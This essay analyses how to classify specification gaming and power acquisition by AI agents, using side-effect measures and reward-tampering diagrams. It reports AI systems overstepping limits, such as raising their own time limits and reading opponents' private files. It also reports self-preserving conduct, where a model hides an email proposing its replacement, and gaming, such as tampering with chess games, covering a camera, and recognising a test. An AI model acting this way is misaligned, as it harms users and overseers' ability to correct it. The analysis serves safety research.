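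A robot that holds a door open with its arm makes no lasting change in any of these senses, because the door swings shut when the robot lets go. If the robot wedges the door open, the change lasts after the action ends, but the robot can easily remove the wedge. Whether a change is reversible doesn't determine whether it lasts beyond the session. A vase that breaks in a simulation stays broken for the rest of the episode, but it is whole again when the simulator resets. A line that a model adds to a file on a real server can remain for years after the session, even though it is easy to delete.

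### How long to wait before looking

The most precise tools for this test come from research on side effects, which are disruptions an agent causes that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) both describe methods that subtract a penalty for such disruptions from the agent's reward. An evaluator can measure disruptions in the same way in a finished case, without applying the penalty.

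An evaluator can test whether a change outlasts the action by comparing two branches. The agent acts in one and does nothing at that step in the other, then stays idle in both. If the branches still differ some steps later, the change has outlasted the action. Krakovna and colleagues call these idle continuations inaction rollouts. In their example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact in both branches at first, but it later falls off the belt and breaks in the branch where the agent acted.

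Turner and colleagues show how much the waiting time can matter. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and it earns 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount rate of γ, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) points. If the evaluator compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference is only 1 point, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. If the evaluator compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing until shutdown, the difference is the full 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points when γ is 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

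### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure irreversibility by asking which states the agent can still get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N_π(x; y)],

where N_π(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. When γ_r is exactly 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to y, however long it takes. Relative reachability is then

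d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, and S is the set of all states. For each state, the formula takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counts any increase as zero, and averages the results.

Suppose a robot can be in a workshop or a storeroom, and a vase can be intact or broken. That makes four states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase. With γ_r = 1, relative reachability is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/2.

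With that setting, only irreversible changes count. With a lower value, changes that the agent could undo count too. At γ_r = 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues also tried, a change that takes ten steps to undo lowers the reachability of the original state from 1 to about 0.90, while an irreversible change lowers it to 0.

Asking only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state is of very little use to an evaluator, because almost every action is irreversible in some detail. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure on a small simulated grid, where an agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. Pushing the box down trapped it in a corner, while pushing it right left it movable but made the agent's route slightly longer. Both pushes were strictly irreversible, because even if the agent pushed the box back, the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The measure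 therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and agents trained with it took the short route and trapped the box. Relative reachability penalized the downward push more, because a box in a corner rules out many more states.

A more basic problem with using relative reachability to classify acquisitions is that it measures only lost reachability, while an acquisition is a gain. An agent that makes a thousand new states reachable and closes off none scores zero.

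### The attainable utility penalty

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for other things it might have been asked to do. Q_{R_i}(s, a) is the highest return the agent can expect under R_i if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally for that goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

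PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_{R_i}(s, a) − Q_{R_i}(s, ∅)|.

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive amounts. Suppose now that the storeroom door is about to lock for good. The robot uses the vase as a doorstop, which keeps the door open but breaks the vase. With three auxiliary goals and made-up values, the calculation looks like this:

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the robot does nothing | Value if it wedges the door | Change |
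|---|---|---|---|
| Display flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fetch parts from the storeroom | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Sweep the workshop | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty is 10 + 10 + 0 = 20. A robot that gained nothing and ruined two of these goals would also score 20, so an evaluator cannot tell acquisition from damage by the total. Adding the signed changes is no better, because the gain and the loss cancel to zero. An evaluator should report the gain of 10 and the loss of 10 separately.

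Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it observes later. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent destroyed a dish of sushi and put a vase in its place, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses because avoiding shutdown increases an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone does nothing to discourage it. In one of their five small grid environments, the agent could reach its goal only by first disabling an off switch. With their full method, the agent left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests. With relative reachability or a version of their method that counted only losses, it disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty when they compared the agent's behaviour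 with doing nothing from the start, but they warn that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people want.

Turner and colleagues usually generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, but as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. An evaluator may therefore not need a long list, at least in worlds this small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists among the method's limitations that it requires the optimal values for every auxiliary goal and that there is no principled way to set how heavily the penalty should weigh against the reward. An evaluator who only wants to measure a change can ignore the weighting but still needs the optimal values. Nobody can compute the best possible outcome of every alternative task for a language model on a real server, so the evaluator has to estimate.

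Neither measure captures duration by itself. Averaging the signed changes over many random goals gives roughly a difference in POWER, which repeats the general-usefulness test. The persistence test adds only a waiting period, to measure how much of the gain remains after the agent has stopped acting.

### The arm that moved the table

Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples includes a simulated robotic arm whose task was to slide a block to a target position on a table. The arm got the block to the target by moving the table.

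The table stays where the arm left it, so the change outlasts the action. It probably doesn't outlast the episode, since simulators for this kind of training normally reset everything before the next attempt. On a physical robot without an automatic reset, the same movement would also affect the next attempt, so whether the change outlasts the episode depends on whether the environment is reset, not on what the arm did. The change is irreversible if the arm can't push the table back, which might be the case if the table has moved out of reach.

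The arm has not acquired anything under any of these readings. Moving the table gives it no energy or computing time and no obvious new course of action, and if some blocks are now harder to reach, it has lost options.

The intended solution would also have left a lasting change, because the block would have ended up somewhere else. A lasting change is often the point of a task, or necessary to it, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The intended solution is therefore again the best baseline, and only the table's new position counts.

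### The AI Scientist's time limit

The second case involves a real resource. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on language models that carries out small machine learning projects from start to finish. It proposes an idea, edits a starter program to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for less than 15 dollars. A coding assistant called Aider does the programming. If an experiment fails or takes too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which can change the code and try again up to four times.

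The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they had given the system two hours to complete its code runs. In one case the experiments hit this limit. The system was supposed to make the code faster, but it edited the code to raise the limit to four hours. In another case it added a command that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The researchers found such attempts easy to spot and patch.

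Computing time is a resource in the strict sense, and the intended solution would not have gained any extra, so this case looks much more like acquisition than the moved table does. But the edit and the computing time have different results on the persistence test.

The edited line stays in the file after the system has moved on to something else. It might not outlast the project, because Lu and colleagues start the system from a template they provide, and a fresh copy would have the old limit. The edit is also easy to reverse, and the new number has no value of its own. The valuable part is the two extra hours, if the system actually got them, and they can't be recovered once the experiment has used them.

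Under this test, the computing time alone would not count as a lasting gain, but the edit would count as a small one, since every later run of the same script could also take four hours. It is better to apply the test to the edit, because the edit determines how much computing time the system can use. For the same reason, a stolen password matters more than any single login.

### Lasting damage and fleeting access

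A lasting change is not enough to show that an agent acquired something, because clumsiness can also cause lasting changes. Turner imagines an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise it for that. The card may stay there for months, and its owner can't use it in the meantime, but the AI can do nothing it couldn't do before. Broken vases, trapped boxes and the displaced table are similar cases.

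Persistence is not necessary either, because an agent can gain something valuable without making a lasting change to its environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) places text-based games inside a simulated file system and plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically, for example by recording which files a model opens. In one game, two players with private instructions have to agree on how to split $2. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a file containing its opponent's instructions and learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents. It then planned to propose keeping $1.50 for itself.

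Gemini did not change the file by reading it, so the test would find no change to the environment under any of its three interpretations, even though the information was worth money in the game. The o1-preview model's use of the container host raises a similar problem, because most of the value lay in having access for a few minutes, whatever happened to the container it started.

Roth and colleagues also give some idea of how many such cases a strict persistence test would miss. They ran twelve models on eight two-player games, with three games in a row per run. On average, the models read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5 percent of runs, and in only 3.8 percent, they edited a file whose contents the game then showed to the opponent on every turn. Only the editing changed the environment, so an evaluator who required a lasting change would have dismissed most of the cheating in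 these games. Editing may be rarer because it is harder to discover or use.

Persistence is therefore more useful for describing a gain than for deciding whether there was one. Once an evaluator has identified a gain by some other means, it helps to know whether the agent could use it for two hours, for the rest of the session or indefinitely. A longer-lasting gain gives the agent more chances to use it, including for purposes it did not have when it made the change. But a very short one can be enough if the agent needs it only once, for example to copy a file.

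### Memory kept across games

Agents with memory complicate the test further because they can carry information from one task to the next without visibly changing the world. Roth and colleagues studied this with Wordle, a game in which the player has a limited number of guesses to find a secret five-letter word. They planted the answer in the file system. Each run had ten games, and the model kept its full memory of the earlier ones.

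GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each run 20 times, for 600 games in all. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this set-up. The first three cheated by reading the answer file. They often played several games before first reading it, and after that they almost always read it again. The cheating rate was substantially higher in games after a model had first cheated than it was overall.

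Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign of deliberate exploitation. They are right that the repetition is hard to attribute to chance, but the comparison doesn't show that cheating makes a model more inclined to cheat again. Once a model has found the answer file, it can return to the same location, so cheating again takes almost no effort. The model may also have been more inclined to explore the file system from the start in runs with an early hack.

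Another experiment suggests that knowing the answer's location matters a great deal. The Wordle answer was hidden at six levels of difficulty, and each model was run 30 times per level. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen and Kimi read the file in every run at the easiest level, where the prompt told them where it was, and in none at the harder levels. Being told the location may also have looked like permission to use the file. In one published reasoning trace, Gemini refers to a file it decrypted in the previous game and considers whether the same approach will work again. A cleaner experiment would compare a model that is told the location but has no history of cheating with one that remembers cheating but has to search again.

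Reading the file did not alter the file system, but text about the earlier games carried over to later ones in the model's context, which is the input it receives at each step. This text could be considered part of the agent, because it shapes what the agent does next as a person's memory would. It could also be considered part of the environment, because software outside the model stores it and a developer can delete it without changing the model.

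A useful check is to imagine replacing the agent with a different model that has never seen the task, while everything else stays the same. If the new model would have the same advantage, the change is in the environment. A note in a file passes this check because any model with access to the file can read it. Roth and colleagues' two-player games include a scratchpad file that a model could use this way for the length of a game. A habit that training has fixed in a model's parameters fails the check because the new model doesn't have those parameters.

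A model's context falls between agent and environment, depending on what the surrounding software does with it. If the context disappears when the run ends, it is more natural to count it as part of the agent. If the software saves it and gives it to whichever model comes next, it works like a note in a file. In the Wordle experiment, the model kept its knowledge of where to look from one game to the next, but only within the run of ten. The persistence test covers the environment, so it would find no lasting change, even though the model began the next game better placed to cheat than it had been in the first. An evaluator should record such an advantage separately and say where it is stored, because that determines who else could use it and how to remove it. A developer can quickly delete a note or clear a context, but removing a trained habit usually takes more training.

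## Do other agents have fewer options afterwards?

The other-agents test is whether other agents can achieve less afterwards than they could have under the baseline. It identifies losses, while the tests of usefulness and persistence identify gains, and either can occur without the other. For example, Turner's imagined AI causes a loss without a gain when it kicks a credit card under a fridge.

To apply the test, an evaluator lists the goals another agent might have and compares how well it could pursue each of them after the gaming behaviour and under the baseline. The average loss of agent j is

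L_j = E_{g∼G_j}[V_j(g; baseline) − V_j(g; gaming)].

Here G_j is a probability distribution over the goals agent j might have, g is a goal drawn from it, and V_j is the best result agent j could get for g. The test uses possible goals because locking a library reduces its readers' options even on a day when none of them planned to visit. Gains on some goals can offset losses on others in an average, so it is better to report gains and losses separately.

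Whether other agents have fewer options afterwards depends on what we assume the gaming agent will do next. Suppose an agent secretly copies the key to a colleague's office. The colleague can still do everything she could before if the agent never uses the key, but she can't get in at all if it uses the key to enter and change the lock. An evaluator should calculate her lost options from what the agent actually does, and record the worst it could do as control it has gained over her.

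### A seeker without a ramp

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of learning agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. According to OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a post about the project, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that a game lasted 240 moves and that the seekers could not move for the first 96.

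After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes and walls. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders then learned to push the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them in place. They also found a bug in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers as explaining that hiders could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

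A simple model shows what the seekers lost. Suppose a seeker can end the game outside the fort, on top of its wall or inside it, and needs a ramp for the last two. With independent, uniform rewards as before, the seeker's POWER is 3/4 with the ramp and 1/2 without it, so its average loss is 1/4. The seeker loses nothing for the third of goals where staying outside was already the best outcome, and an average of 3/8 for the rest.

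Tarsney's notion of inclusion leads to the same conclusion without requiring a distribution of goals. Without the ramp, the seeker can bring about only some of the outcomes it could bring about with it.

The size of the loss depends on the baseline, because the hiders could have locked the ramp instead. Locking it seemed just as effective until, after almost 390 million games, the seekers learned to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, jump onto the box and ride it around the arena, which the OpenAI team called box surfing. Seekers needed a ramp to get onto a box, so box surfing worked when the ramp was locked but not when it was outside the arena. If box surfing gives a seeker access to the same three places, its options are as follows.

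| Position of the ramp | Seeker that has not learned to box surf | Seeker that has learned to box surf |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 3 outcomes, POWER 3/4 | 3 outcomes, POWER 3/4 |
| Locked at the edge | 1 outcome, POWER 1/2 | 3 outcomes, POWER 3/4 |
| Outside the arena | 1 outcome, POWER 1/2 | 1 outcome, POWER 1/2 |

The first seeker loses no POWER when the ramp is removed rather than locked, but the second loses 1/4. An evaluator who considered only what the seekers could do at the time would have missed a loss that mattered later. For the other-agents test, it is therefore worth calculating POWER both from what the other agent knows how to do and from what it could learn to do.

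### A move that crashed the opponents

An agent can earn its reward by causing other agents' losses, or those losses can be a by-product. Lehman and colleagues describe a clear example of the first kind. In 1997, the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm.

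The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. Its designers had used an encoding that let it choose squares extremely far away. The network evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their internal representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

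Another agent's loss is a means, rather than a by-product, if the system would have done worse without that loss and with everything else unchanged. If the opponents had had enough memory, the distant move would have been a wasted turn, so their crash was the means to the win. The CoastRunners boat also crashed into other boats, but it earned its points by hitting targets. It would probably have scored much the same if the other boats had not been damaged, so any harm to them was a by-product.

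Whether another agent's loss is the means to the reward or a by-product depends on what caused the reward, regardless of what the agent intended. Nothing in Lehman and colleagues' account suggests that the network represented its opponents' memory or planned to exhaust it. Evolution selected networks that won, and these networks won by crashing their opponents. The distinction still helps predict whether the loss will persist. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it tends to preserve a loss that is the means to the reward, whereas a by-product can disappear as soon as the agent finds a slightly better way to earn reward.

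*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a related case from a strategy game, reported by Christoph Salge and colleagues in 2008. An evolutionary process was more likely to eliminate AI players that lost, so crashing the game was an advantage, and several players developed ways to do it. A crash stops both sides from playing the rest of the match, but only the side that was about to lose benefits.

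### Permitted competition

Limiting the opponent is part of the task in any contest. A chess player who checkmates leaves the opponent without a legal move, and nobody considers that an abuse. Scores don't distinguish abuse from fair play either, since in a game like hide-and-seek each team's reward is the exact opposite of the other's. The other-agents test therefore needs some notion of permitted competition, or it would flag every victory.

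The standard can't be what the software allows, because the software allows every exploit that works. Surprise is also a poor standard. Quanta Magazine reports that the OpenAI team was not surprised when the hiders locked the ramps, but had not expected box surfing, which Baker found exciting. Yet box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground.

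The designers' intentions are a better guide. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics engine. By this standard, agents may lock a ramp but not push it through a wall. Strictly speaking, box surfing is also ruled out, although the researchers enjoyed it.

Designers rarely write such wishes down, so an evaluator needs a rule that works without them. One reasonable rule is that a loss is permitted if it results from moves the contest gives its players and those moves work as the rules describe. Pushing a ramp is a normal move in hide-and-seek, but walls are supposed to stop ramps. Tic-tac-toe players are allowed to mark squares, but a mark is supposed to occupy a square, not use up the opponent's memory.

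One could object to the tic-tac-toe verdict that distant squares are part of the game on an infinite board, so a program that can't cope with them is a bad player. *Specification Gaming Examples* calls the moves invalid, and Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent", but the crashed opponents were the ones that forfeited. Crashing a fragile opponent was fair if the course was also meant to test whether students could write robust software, but the win falls outside permitted competition if the course was meant to test only skill at five-in-a-row. The second reading seems more natural, since the distant move did nothing to build a row.

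The rules of a game can also permit a loss of options in a case that is still specification gaming. In a simulated football exercise on Krakovna's list, a player alone against the goalkeeper was supposed to score but learned to kick the ball out of bounds instead. The goalkeeper then had to throw the ball in, which gave the player a clear shot at goal. The designers hadn't intended this, but the goalkeeper left the goal exposed because of the rules, not a bug. By contrast, when Murphy's game-playing program was about to lose at ice hockey, it forced a draw by exploiting a bug that made an opposing player disappear, something the rules of hockey don't allow.

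In a contest, the opponent's loss should be measured as the difference between what it could have achieved against permitted play and what it could achieve against the exploit.

### The chess study and later work

A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues shows why this baseline needs care. They asked reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, to win at chess. The models interfered with the game instead of winning it on the board. This falls outside permitted competition, because the rules of chess let players move pieces but not change how the game runs. The opponent's loss was also how the models got their result.

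How much the opponent lost depends on how the model would otherwise have played. If the baseline is the intended solution, a legal win for the model, the opponent lost almost nothing, because it would have been beaten anyway. But a model might interfere because it can't win legally, and the interference then takes away a win the opponent would have had. In a contest, the evaluator should therefore compare the exploit with the legal play the agent was capable of, even if that play wouldn't have won.

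*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study as covering a single toy setting. It introduces eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Every frontier model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of these settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

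They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed their specifications more often after training, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness or giving them a way to abandon the task reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

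These findings make it less likely that the chess result was specific to chess. They don't show how often a model would interfere with an opponent, because none of the eight settings is a contest.

### Gains that cost nobody anything

Many acquisitions pass the general-usefulness test without depriving anyone. The circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers took nothing from those computers. When the AI Scientist raised its own time limit, other people lost something only if they were waiting for the same machine. If the machine would otherwise have been idle, the gain was absolute, meaning that nobody else lost anything.

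Yaeger's simulated organisms, which ate their own children, are harder to classify because the parents gained by creating the agents that lost. The children lost everything compared with what they would have had if their parents had left them alone. But if the parents had foraged instead, those children might never have been born, so it is unclear what they lost. An evaluator can reasonably compare outcomes from the moment the parents decide to eat a living child, because by then another agent exists and has something to lose.

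When a resource is scarce, the agent that takes it can gain much less than the other agent loses. Suppose two robots share a building with six rooms. Each robot has three rooms that only it can use, and each room is one permanent outcome for that robot, so both have a POWER of 3/4. If the first robot takes over two of the second's rooms, it has five outcomes and a POWER of 5/6, while the second has one outcome and a POWER of 1/2. The second robot has lost 1/4, three times the 1/12 that the first gained. An evaluator who measured only the first robot's gain would call this a minor acquisition.

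The example also shows that the robots' total POWER can change even when the number of rooms is fixed, since it falls from 3/2 to 4/3 when one robot takes the rooms. If the first robot had instead gained two newly built rooms, its POWER would have risen by the same 1/12 without reducing anyone else's. Whether power is scarce therefore depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues' theorems do not settle this question because they concern a single agent.

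### Do designers, evaluators and users count?

Designers, evaluators and users have goals too, so they can lose options just as opponents can. Including them changes how some cases are classified.

The test can include designers as long as it counts what they can still achieve, not whether they are disappointed. Specification gaming by definition gives designers an outcome they did not intend, so every case would pass if disappointment counted as a loss. After the boat race, OpenAI could change the reward function and train the boat again, so the designers lost some time but could still do everything they wanted to do.

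A better criterion comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which defines loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Steering is the more useful part of that definition here, because nearly every known case of specification gaming surprised its designers, so a criterion based on prediction would be too broad. Designers and evaluators have lost options if they are less able than under the baseline to notice what the system is doing, correct it or stop it.

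Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, described by Lehman and colleagues, shows how the answer to this question can change a case's classification. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates without letting them evolve to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it, then replicated faster outside it. When Ofria varied the test, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, which let many of them pass.

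If only other organisms count as agents, the only ones that lost options are any slower organisms the fast replicators crowded out, which is ordinary competition in such a simulation. If Ofria also counts, the losses include his ability to hold replication rates steady, which was the purpose of his procedure. He regained it by tracking rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. His loss should still be recorded, but as the mildest degree of loss of control, called deviation, on a scale by Stix and colleagues (2025) that Uuk and colleagues summarise. It did little harm and could be interrupted.

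Users are easier to include because they can lose something beyond the result they asked for. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model decides which emails its user should read. In one email, a colleague suggests replacing the model with a better email assistant. In a comparison version, the colleague suggests replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore the email when it proposed replacing the model itself.

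A model that hides the email leaves the user less able to replace the model. The user could still find another assistant, but may not know that a better one exists. This counts as a loss under the version of POWER that considers only what an agent knows how to do. The loss also helps the model stay in use, so the model gains in a small way at the user's expense, without any contest to justify it.

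The other settings also include losses that the score alone would not show. A model playing a salesperson could meet its quota by recording someone else's sale as its own, which takes credit from a colleague, or by confirming a sale with too large a discount, which costs the company money. The researchers counted both as gaming because the model reached its quota. A model playing a customer service agent could leave out the link for rating its performance when the customer was hostile, so that customer had no chance to use the link. The researchers compared hostile with friendly customers to detect this, though tact could also explain a missing link.

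Designers, evaluators and users should count as other agents, but an evaluator should report their losses separately from those of opponents. Permitted competition excuses many of an opponent's losses, but it excuses a loss to the person who set the task only if that person agreed to be treated as an opponent.

### Measuring human power

Two recent proposals measure what people can achieve and would have AI systems protect or increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to pursue diverse goals. They combine the long-term power of many people into a single objective for an AI agent. The objective covers a wide variety of possible goals and accounts for social norms and the limits of human reasoning. The agent maximises it "softly", favouring better actions but not always choosing the best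 one. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that this might be safer than having an agent maximise a direct measure of human welfare.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measures on the effective number of goals a person can attain, where a goal is a way the person would like the world to be. It estimates this number from a model of the world, a model of how people with different goals behave, and the AI system's policy, which may not depend on which goal a person actually has. The estimate mainly needs statistical data on what people in general want, so nobody has to work out a particular person's goals. Such data would also help with an old difficulty in calculating POWER, because it gives evaluators a reason to ignore distinctions that no one cares about.

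Both proposals are objectives for designing AI systems, but an evaluator could use the same kind of measure to classify a finished case. In a simple version, the evaluator adds up the probabilities that a person can attain each goal. Someone who is certain to attain two goals and has an even chance of attaining a third scores 2.5. If the agent's behaviour makes one of the two certain goals unattainable, the score falls to 1.5.

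Combining such numbers across people requires a decision about inequality. Suppose one policy leaves two people with four attainable goals each, and another leaves one person with eight and the other with one. The second policy has the higher total, nine goals to eight. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse objective gives less weight to additional power for someone who already has a lot. One simple way to do this is to add base-2 logarithms, which gives the equal policy 2 + 2 = 4 and the unequal policy 3 + 0 = 3. But even an inequality-averse total can rise while one person loses options, so anyone classifying a case should list each person's loss before combining the numbers.

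A measure of human power also doesn't count losses to other programs. It would show no loss when the hiders removed the ramp or when the distant move crashed the other tic-tac-toe programs, except perhaps to the students who had written those programs. It fits the email assistant much better, provided that its model of human behaviour is realistic. If the model assumes that users always find the best available assistant, the measure would show no loss from the hidden email, even though a real user who never learns of the alternative is unlikely to choose it.

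## Does the agent gain influence over its reward?

The reward-channel test is whether the agent gained influence over the process that produces its reward. The reward channel is everything between the state of the task and the reward received: sensors, evaluators, scoring code and stored scores. A student can get better marks by changing a mark in the teacher's register or by guessing the exam questions and memorising the answers, but only the first method involves influence over this channel.

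The test is useless if read loosely, because every agent that earns reward affects its reward, and an agent that games its specification usually earns more than it should. The CoastRunners boat would pass by hitting targets in its lagoon, but so would a boat that hit a few targets while racing properly. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define "reward tampering" more narrowly, as an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. This excludes exploiting a badly chosen reward function.

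### Three ways to raise a score

The reward is F(O(s)), where s is the state of the task, O is the process that shows this state to the scorer, and F is the rule that turns what the scorer sees into a number. The scorer may be a program or a person. An agent can raise the reward by changing any of the three parts.

| Grade of influence | What the agent changes | Path from action to reward |
|---|---|---|
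| Scoring through the task | The state of the task, s | Action → state of the task → what the scorer sees → reward |
| Changing the view | The process that shows the task to the scorer, O | Action → sensor or line of sight → what the scorer sees → reward |
| Changing the scorer | The scoring rule, F, or the stored score | Action → scoring rule or stored score → reward |

The only actions that pass the reward-channel test are changing the information the scorer receives and changing the scorer itself. Overwriting a stored score counts as changing the scorer because the agent then needs neither a good outcome nor misleading information to get a high score.

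Two thought experiments help to tell the grades apart. If the same scorer would give the same outcome a lower score with an accurate view of it, the view was wrong. If a clean copy of the scorer would give a lower score for the same outcome and view, something had altered the scorer. If neither change would lower the score, the agent scored through the task. We also need evidence that the agent caused the fault, since a sensor can be broken from the start.

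### Causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw these routes as causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Dotted arrows lead into decisions and show what information the agent has when it decides.

The diagrams make it easier to find an agent's instrumental goals, which are defined as events that the agent can cause and that increase the reward it observes. An event can be an instrumental goal only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from a decision, through the event, to a reward. Such a chain shows only that the goal is possible, because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another, not that it does. To classify a finished case, we still have to find out what the agent actually changed.

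The running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number in the grid sets the reward for each diamond, and another sets the reward for each rock. The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but the grid starts with these values swapped. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also switch either number between −1 and +1 by stepping on it.

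Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. With the faulty starting values, an agent that gathers only the rocks earns 2 points per step. After the user corrects the values, its best option is to gather only the diamond, for 1 point. If it instead sets both values to +1 and gathers everything, it earns 3 points, although the user would value that outcome at 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that maximises observed reward will set both values to +1.

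In this example, walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering. The agent leaves the scorer unchanged, so a comparison with doing nothing would show no influence. In the intended solution, the agent passes the user and gets corrected, and a comparison with that shows that the agent has kept a scorer the user would have corrected. The reward-channel test therefore needs the intended solution as its baseline when the designers expected to update the reward.

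In a second version of the grid, the reward function stays fixed, but the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can earn the maximum by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal. This is a changed view because the reward function still correctly counts the diamonds in the observation it receives.

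When the agent relies on the same picture as the scorer, tampering with that picture also stops the agent from seeing the real diamonds. Its incentive to tamper is stronger if it has a separate view, because it can still see the diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues point out that identifying tampering with the reward function requires more than an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards. Someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers assumed would hold. In the grid, stepping on a number is tampering only because we labelled that tile as part of the scorer. As with the task boundary, a verdict should state where the channel begins and ends.

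### The hand that only appeared to grasp

A classic example of a changed view comes from research on learning from human judgements instead of a hand-written reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains the agent to maximise it.

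People judge only a small part of what the agent does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that an agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

In another task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth.

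With an accurate view, for example from a second camera at the side, the person would have seen the gap and preferred a clip of a real grasp. Under the replacement check, the case therefore counts as "changing the view". One could object that the hand did nothing to the camera, which still showed whatever was in front of it. On that reading, the robot only found a state that people overrated, so the case counts as "scoring through the task".

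Everitt and colleagues answer this objection by defining a changed view in terms of how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task, not to the whole scene. If an agent holds a picture in front of a camera, the camera still works, but its image no longer shows the facts needed for scoring. Likewise, while the hand blocked the line of sight, the video would have looked much the same whether or not the hand held the object.

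Each mistaken choice by the person also became training data for the learned reward function. The hand's position affected the video, which influenced the person's choice, which in turn shaped the function that produced the reward. Once that function had learned to value the pose, a better camera would not have corrected it until the person made new comparisons. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of influence feedback tampering and count it as tampering with the reward function. The case is best recorded as one in which the agent changed what the person saw and, as a result, also altered the reward function.

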